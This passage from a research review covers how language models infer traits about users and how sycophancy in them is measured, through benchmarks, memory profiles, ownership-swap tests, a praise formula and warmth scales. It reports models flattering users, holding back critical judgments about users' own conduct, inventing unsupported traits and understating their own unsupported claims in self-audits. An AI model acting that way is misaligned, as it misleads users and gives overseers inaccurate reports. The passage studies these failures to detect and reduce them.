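Each model also audited its own responses by extracting the claims and applying the same four labels. Qwen3-8B labeled 13% of its claims unsupported, while the judge labeled 49% unsupported. Kimi K2.5 labeled 58% of its claims unsupported, compared with the judge's 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to show more of it by the judge's labels, with a rank correlation of −.60. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.90 to +.06, so there may be no real relationship. Still, a buyer shouldn't choose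 a model because it reports few unsupported claims, since the audits partly measure how strictly a model labels itself.

The audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. If one response had more unsupported claims than the model's median response and another had fewer, the model's own audit would rank the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

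Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot on stored profiles, with two personas and eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. For one persona, it inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept that entry even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Some growth was inevitable because the instructions told models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, but the model should at least have reconsidered this one.

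### Claims drawn from real conversations

Stored facts about real users have been better supported. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to memory from conversations that users donated, and found that 84% were directly grounded in what the users had written. Saving a fact is much easier than describing someone's home, though some entries were about character. One recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly in career decisions.

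Inferring lasting traits from conversations is harder. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had Llama 3.3 extract lasting attributes from the chatbot conversations of 47 real users and 30 invented ones. Three annotators marked each of 1,983 attributes as accepted, rejected or uncertain. They judged an additional 22% of attributes problematic when the users were real, so benchmarks with invented users may make this task look easier than it is.

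Of the "uncertain" verdicts, 54% involved overgeneralization, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. Another 16% came from mistaking details of a task for facts about the user. In one case, the model inferred from a fictional cover letter that a user had five years of marketing experience. GPT-5.4 sorted the verdicts into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

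The annotators often disagreed, with a kappa of .31. The MirageBench judge and its human checker had a kappa of .90 when judging whether a claim was supported, but they had three short facts to check it against. A real conversation is longer and more ambiguous, and people differ on how much evidence they need to infer a trait.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' verdicts to flag weak attributes, then sent the flagged ones back to the model for revision. In a test with 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Some of that gain could have come from the model making attributes vaguer. If it changed "is learning French" to "is interested in languages", people would accept the attribute more easily, but it would also fit many more people.

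### Support, truth and distinctiveness

A claim about a user raises three separate questions: whether the evidence supports it, whether it is true, and whether it distinguishes this user from others. Suppose the nurse who is studying for an exam and sleeping badly has noisy neighbors, doesn't worry about the exam, and looked after her younger brothers as a child. She hasn't told the chatbot any of these last three facts.

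| Claim about the nurse | Supported? | True? | Separates her from most users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about other people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worry about the exam keeps her awake | Plausibly | No | Yes |
| She looked after her brothers as a child | No | Yes | Yes |
| She is a nurse studying for an exam | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last claim passes all three tests but only repeats what she wrote. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes facts like this, which a system extracts from a user's messages, from conclusions it derives from those facts. It argues that an interface should let users trace both to the original messages. The nurse could then see that nothing she wrote mentions brothers.

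Each question needs different evidence. Anyone who has the conversation can judge whether it supports a claim, as the MirageBench judge did. Judging whether the claim is true requires independent knowledge of the person, and judging whether it is distinctive requires base rates or descriptions of other users. MirageBench also compared claims with the invented profiles, but its main measure counts a correct claim as over-inference if the conversation doesn't support it. It should, because although the claim about the nurse's brothers is right, a model that made the same guess about every nurse would usually be wrong.

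## Testing whether a model judges users more favorably than the evidence warrants

A claim about a user can have some support and still be exaggerated. A nurse who says she has studied every evening for a month has given evidence of discipline, but not of exceptional discipline. The older tests can miss this flattery because most of them measure whether a description fits one person better than another, and an overly kind description can still fit the right person much better.

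### Five users and an extra point

Suppose colleagues rate the patience of five users from 0 to 20, and two language models score the same users from their conversations.

| User | Colleagues | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| D | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| E | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Mean | 10 | 11 | 12.6 |

The first model adds one point to everyone's score, which leaves its correlation with the colleagues' ratings at 1.00. An identification test doesn't detect the extra point either. If B knows that his colleagues would rate him at about 7 and looks for the nearest of the model's five scores, he picks the 8, which is his own. The other four users also pick correctly. Blind ratings also miss the extra point, because it cancels out.

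The second model overrates impatient people most. It rates A six points too high and does not overrate E, yet its ratings correlate .98 with the colleagues' ratings.

Both models' average scores, 11 and 12.6, are higher than the outside criterion's average of 10, which shows that they judge users too favorably. A model that had little evidence but didn't favor users would also score A too high, because it would keep every score close to the average. But it would score E too low by a similar amount, so its mean would stay near 10.

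*PACIFIC* (2026) reports a result like the second model's. A language model that inferred Big Five traits from users' stated preferences identified every high trait correctly but only 0% to 40% of the low ones, depending on the trait. A model that always answered "high" would also get every high trait right. Overall accuracy rose from 54.5% to 85.7% when the model judged answer choices in the abstract instead of a user's preferences. That fits a reluctance to describe users unfavorably, but answer choices may also be easier to interpret than preferences.

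Average scores can also differ because a model and a questionnaire use their numbers differently. Measuring undesirable traits helps rule this out. A model that gives high numbers to everything will overstate both patience and irritability, whereas a flattering model will overstate patience but understate irritability. *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) found that all six models it tested overestimated socially valued traits and underestimated undesirable ones.

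The criterion must not be flattering either. If users rate their own patience a point too high and the model accepts those ratings, the two averages will match even though both are too high. The Tartu study found gaps between a model's average scores and a questionnaire's for agreeableness and extraversion. Matšenas and colleagues suggest that people may feel different pressure to look good in a conversation and on a questionnaire, so the gap for agreeableness doesn't show which score was wrong. Ratings from the users' colleagues would be more informative.

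Flattery is harder to detect when it targets a different trait in each user. Suppose a model scores five users accurately on five traits, except that it adds five points to the trait each user cares about most, and that trait is different for each user. The average for every trait then rises by only one point. A researcher can detect this flattery by asking users in advance which trait matters most to them, then comparing the model's error on that trait with its error on the other four. In this example, the errors are five points and zero.

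Tailored compliments can also help a model pass an identification test, because people prefer favorable descriptions. Matching the bogus reports for favorability reduces this advantage, as it does in blind ratings, but the test still can't show whether the user deserves the compliments.

### One text, three owners

As another control, the researcher can give a language model the same essay, plan or account of a quarrel in three new conversations, once as the user's own, once as a stranger's and once with no owner named, and ask the same question each time. A human judge would remember the first reading, but a model with its memory switched off has no access to the earlier conversations. This control would have been pointless with an MMPI program, which printed the same report for the same scores whoever they belonged to.

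Suppose a model gives an essay 8 out of 10 when the user claims it, 6 when it is a stranger's and 6 when no author is named. The user's claim has added two points. If the scores were 8, 6 and 8, the model would be marking strangers down instead of marking the user up. The researcher doesn't need to know what the essay deserves, because the text is the same and at least one of two different scores must be wrong. But each version has to be scored several times, since a model's scores vary by chance. Comparing the three scores also won't detect a model that overrates everybody's essays. If all three are 8 and experienced teachers give the essay 5, the researcher needs the teachers' marks to find the problem.

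Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran a version of this test on GPT-5.4-mini using arguments, mathematical work and poems. GPT-4o compared the feedback on each piece with and without an added remark from the user, and judged which was more positive. Excluding ties, the feedback with the remark was more positive in 79.5% of comparisons when the user said "I wrote" the piece, 45.6% when the user said "I did not write" it, and 94.7% when the user said "I really like" it. A remark with no effect would give about 50%, so the model mainly favored the user's own work and was only slightly harsher about other people's. These percentages measure how often the feedback became more positive, not by how much, and a friendlier tone could have been enough to count.

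Grammatical person also affects how readily models agree with an opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared first-person opinions with the same opinions attributed to someone else, and all seven models tested were more sycophantic toward the first-person versions, by 13.6% on average.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of verdicts on people's behavior. It uses 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first commented on "the narrator's actions" in each post, under five wordings of the request, and each model's majority verdict counted as its independent judgment. Each model then received the same post as an ordinary message from a user. GPT-4.1 labeled whether each response implied that the person had acted wrongly,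 and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators (kappa = .78).

In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. The independent judgment was that this was highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the user was the juror, the response was only that it "might have been beneficial" to disclose the connection.

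When answering the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical judgments, the lowest rate. GPT-5 withheld 40.6%, and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%, the highest rate. In their answers, the models rarely criticized users they had independently judged blameless. Llama criticized one of 25 such users, and Claude criticized none of 12.

The number of criticisms a model withholds depends on how many critical judgments it makes as well as how often it withholds them. Claude found fault in 188 of the 200 posts and withheld 52 of those judgments, while Llama found fault in 175 and withheld 81. Claude therefore told the user they were wrong in 136 cases, and Llama in 94.

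Chance is unlikely to explain these rates, because for the six models with published figures, on average 88% to 97% of the five wordings produced the majority verdict. But besides differing in ownership, the first stage explicitly asked for a comment on the person's actions, while the second contained only the post. Some models may have left out a verdict because the message didn't clearly ask for one. Adding the same question to both versions would rule this out.

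### Mood, memory and the consumer app

Researchers can also keep the evidence and whose it is the same, and change what else they tell the model about the user. Li and colleagues added a line to the model's instructions saying that the user had recently been feeling lonely, distressed, joyful or in one of four other moods. On average across the models, mentioning loneliness increased the share of withheld judgments by 12.9 percentage points, and mentioning distress increased it by 10.3. Mentioning joy also increased it, by 7.8 points, so concern for a vulnerable user can't be the whole explanation.

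With a second set of 400 posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, users' bad moods mostly led models to take no position instead of disagreeing. The models rarely switched to agreement. The largest increase in withheld disagreement was 63.2 points, for GPT-4o with angry users, but GPT-4o had independently disagreed with only about 38 of the posts. The effect also depended on how a model learned of the mood. A line about it in Claude's instructions had little effect, but when users themselves said they were distressed, Claude withheld 16 points more of its critical judgments about their conflicts.

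Stored profiles can have larger effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. Five models then responded to ten everyday conflicts, all adapted from posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A response counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

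The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile condensed from that history. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no background | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
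| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the response, which may have caused some of the increase. A useful control would keep the instruction but substitute another student's profile, as in a blind rating study. The researchers did substitute unrelated conversations for the students' own, and these raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For those models, much of the effect of a long history therefore had nothing to do with the user.

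Jain and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how well a model understood a student's personality and how sycophantic it was toward that student. But they measured understanding by the students' own accuracy ratings, with no bogus description for comparison, so the result is only weak evidence that understanding doesn't matter.

Most studies of sycophancy test models through the programming interfaces that developers use, while most people use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two for four models. Its clearest measure used 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side. A model counted as sycophantic if it told both narrators that they were not at fault. ChatGPT did this 24.2 percentage points more often in the app. DeepSeek did it less often in the app (43.0%) than through the programming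 interface (82.3%).

A model's actual judgment might be that neither side was at fault, and the instructions allowed only two verdicts. The rates may therefore overstate sycophancy, but this doesn't explain why the channels differed, because both received the same conflicts. A company that wants to know how its chatbot judges users has to test the app, with its memory and instructions in place.

### When praise is excessive

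Comparing owners shows whether a verdict changes, but not how much praise a single response should contain. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) calculate the appropriate amount from the quality of what the user wrote and the user's expected ability, both scored from 0 to 1. For a mathematics question, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For moral reasoning, it is the score from an existing marking scheme. A language model estimates the expected ability.

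If Δ is quality minus expected ability, the warranted amount of praise is

*W* = α / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁Δ)).

Warranted praise, *W*, therefore rises as a user exceeds expectations, but never passes a ceiling, α. Another model finds each sentence of praise in the response and rates its intensity. The sum of these ratings is the observed praise, *P*. Excess praise is *P* − *W*, or zero if that is negative. The method calculates excess praise separately for the person, their effort and their work, then adds the three with different weights. The researchers fitted the weights and the other constants to their own judgments of which responses praised too much.

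Suppose a five-year-old with an expected ability of 0.2 and an engineer with an expected ability of 0.95 both solve a simple sum. With α = 2, β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 4, the formula gives 1.54 units of warranted praise for the child and 0.28 for the engineer. One unit of praise is therefore acceptable for the child but excessive by 0.72 for the engineer.

The scores matched human judgments well. If one response contains excessive praise and another doesn't, the method gives the first a higher score 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. The researchers made those judgments themselves, but the method also reached 84% against the judgments of two experienced schoolteachers who had no training in the method.

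Across 13,200 test cases, the rate of excessive praise was 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% for GPT-5.4, 29.0% for Qwen3 30B and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude praised excessively in 1.3% of responses about economics questions, which have right answers, and in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning. Asking "What do you think?" roughly doubled GPT-5.4's rate, from 7.1% to 15.2%.

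The models hardly adjusted their praise to the user's performance. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's cases into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, the average amount warranted rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while the average amount GPT-5.4 gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The models most often overpraised insight, by calling ordinary remarks nuanced or original. Users who often receive such praise learn little from it, even when they deserve it.

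However, praise can be warranted without being an accurate assessment. "Great job!" may be suitable encouragement for a child, even though the child's answer is no better than the engineer's. The formula also depends on what people expect of an engineer or a therapist, and those expectations may be stereotypes. A more direct test of a user assessment is whether the user has the strength that the model describes.

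### Whether readers can measure flattery

It would be simpler to ask people whether a response is flattering. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed an eight-item questionnaire for this purpose in three studies with 877 participants. Each participant read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else and rated the chatbot. The items measure three qualities:

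- **Uncritical agreement**, with items such as "Supported A's viewpoint."
- **Obsequiousness**, with items such as "Showed excessive flattery."
- **Excitement**, with items such as "Appeared excited to engage with A."

Readers could easily tell a chatbot instructed to flatter from one instructed to challenge the user. In the second study, the flattering chatbot scored 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging one 2.70. The third study replicated the difference with new conversations, with scores of 3.94 and 2.92.

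But readers liked some of what the scale counts as sycophancy. In those two studies, trust in the chatbot correlated positively with excitement (.24 and .25), negatively with obsequiousness (−.26 and −.34), and close to zero with uncritical agreement. The effect on trust may therefore depend on the kind of flattery, so asking whether people trust or enjoy a chatbot is a poor way to detect it.

Naveed and Fain found the same problem when 200 people discussed policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. People whose chatbot was told to put accuracy first rated its respectfulness at 3.66 out of 5, while those whose chatbot was told to agree with them rated it at 4.47. In a separate test, a simulated user pressed false claims. The accurate version gave correct answers 81.9% of the time, the model without special instructions 59.6%, and the agreeable version 8.7%. Participants'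 ratings of the agreeable version did not differ significantly from their ratings of the model without special instructions.

The scale is better than an approval rating because it asks about specific behavior, but it doesn't ask whether the behavior was justified, so a chatbot that correctly supports a user's view will score higher on uncritical agreement than one that wrongly disputes it. The readers were also onlookers, and Rehani and colleagues point out that flattery may be harder to notice for the person receiving it, since people who think they are right will see agreement as reasonable.

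Language models can apply the scale too, but they use it somewhat differently from people. GPT-4 scored the flattering chatbot 4.92 for excitement and the challenging one 2.76. People who read some of the same conversations in the second study gave scores of 3.93 and 3.51, a much smaller difference. GPT-4 may have detected that one chatbot was sycophantic and raised all of that chatbot's scores as a result.

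### Tact and changed judgments

Some of what these studies count as sycophancy may be good manners. A considerate teacher tells a colleague that an essay is weak but tells the student who wrote it that the argument needs more work, and gives it the same mark either way. Klem and Peters accept that indirect criticism can be appropriate politeness, and that measures that count it as sycophancy may be too broad.

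The objection applies less to the withheld judgments about Reddit users, because Li and colleagues labeled the verdict separately from the tone, so a response that gently said the person had acted wrongly still counted as critical. They measured tone in other ways, such as counting hedges like "perhaps" in responses to the unpopular opinions. Models hedged significantly more in 35 of 49 combinations of model and mood. Responses that disagreed with the user were often also sympathetic.

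A researcher can separate tone from judgment by asking the model for a score along with its prose. For example, the model could rate how disciplined a nurse is compared with other nurses, from 1 to 10. It gives both prose and a score once when the nurse asks about herself and once when the same evidence concerns a stranger. People who haven't seen the evidence or the score then read the response to the nurse and estimate the score from the prose alone. The next table shows three possible results.

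| Score for a stranger | Score for the user | Score readers estimate from the response to the user | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Tact |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | Misleading wording |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | Changed judgment |

In the second case the model's judgment is unchanged, but the nurse will probably think too highly of herself. Readers should also estimate the stranger's score from the response about the stranger, because they can misunderstand neutral prose too, as Chase found with experts' reports. If they overestimate both scores by three points, the error comes from the writing rather than from special treatment of the user.

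In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) use a different method to separate flattery from warmth. A simulated user pressures a model over five messages, and a judge model scores the conversation separately for sycophancy and warmth, so a response can fail either test, both or neither. For sycophancy, the judge finds the sentence that most favors the user's side and checks what would change if it were deleted. The fault is minor if the recommendation would stay the same and serious if the main message would change. For warmth, the judge ignores the sympathetic words and checks whether the rest still responds to what the person shared.

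In 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, eight current models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the time. In another 110 conversations designed to test warmth, Grok failed 26.4% of the time, while each of the other seven models failed at most 5.5% of the time. Grok was therefore the least sycophantic model but also the coldest, which a test of sycophancy alone would not have shown.

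Instructions to put accuracy first had a similar drawback. They cut Gemini's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4% but raised its warmth failures from 5.5% to 41.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and warmth failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote instructions that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. These eliminated most of each model's original sycophancy failures, lowering the rate to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model became colder than it had been without special instructions. Most of the original failures therefore can't be excused as tact. The researchers had tuned the instructions to their own scoring rules, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.
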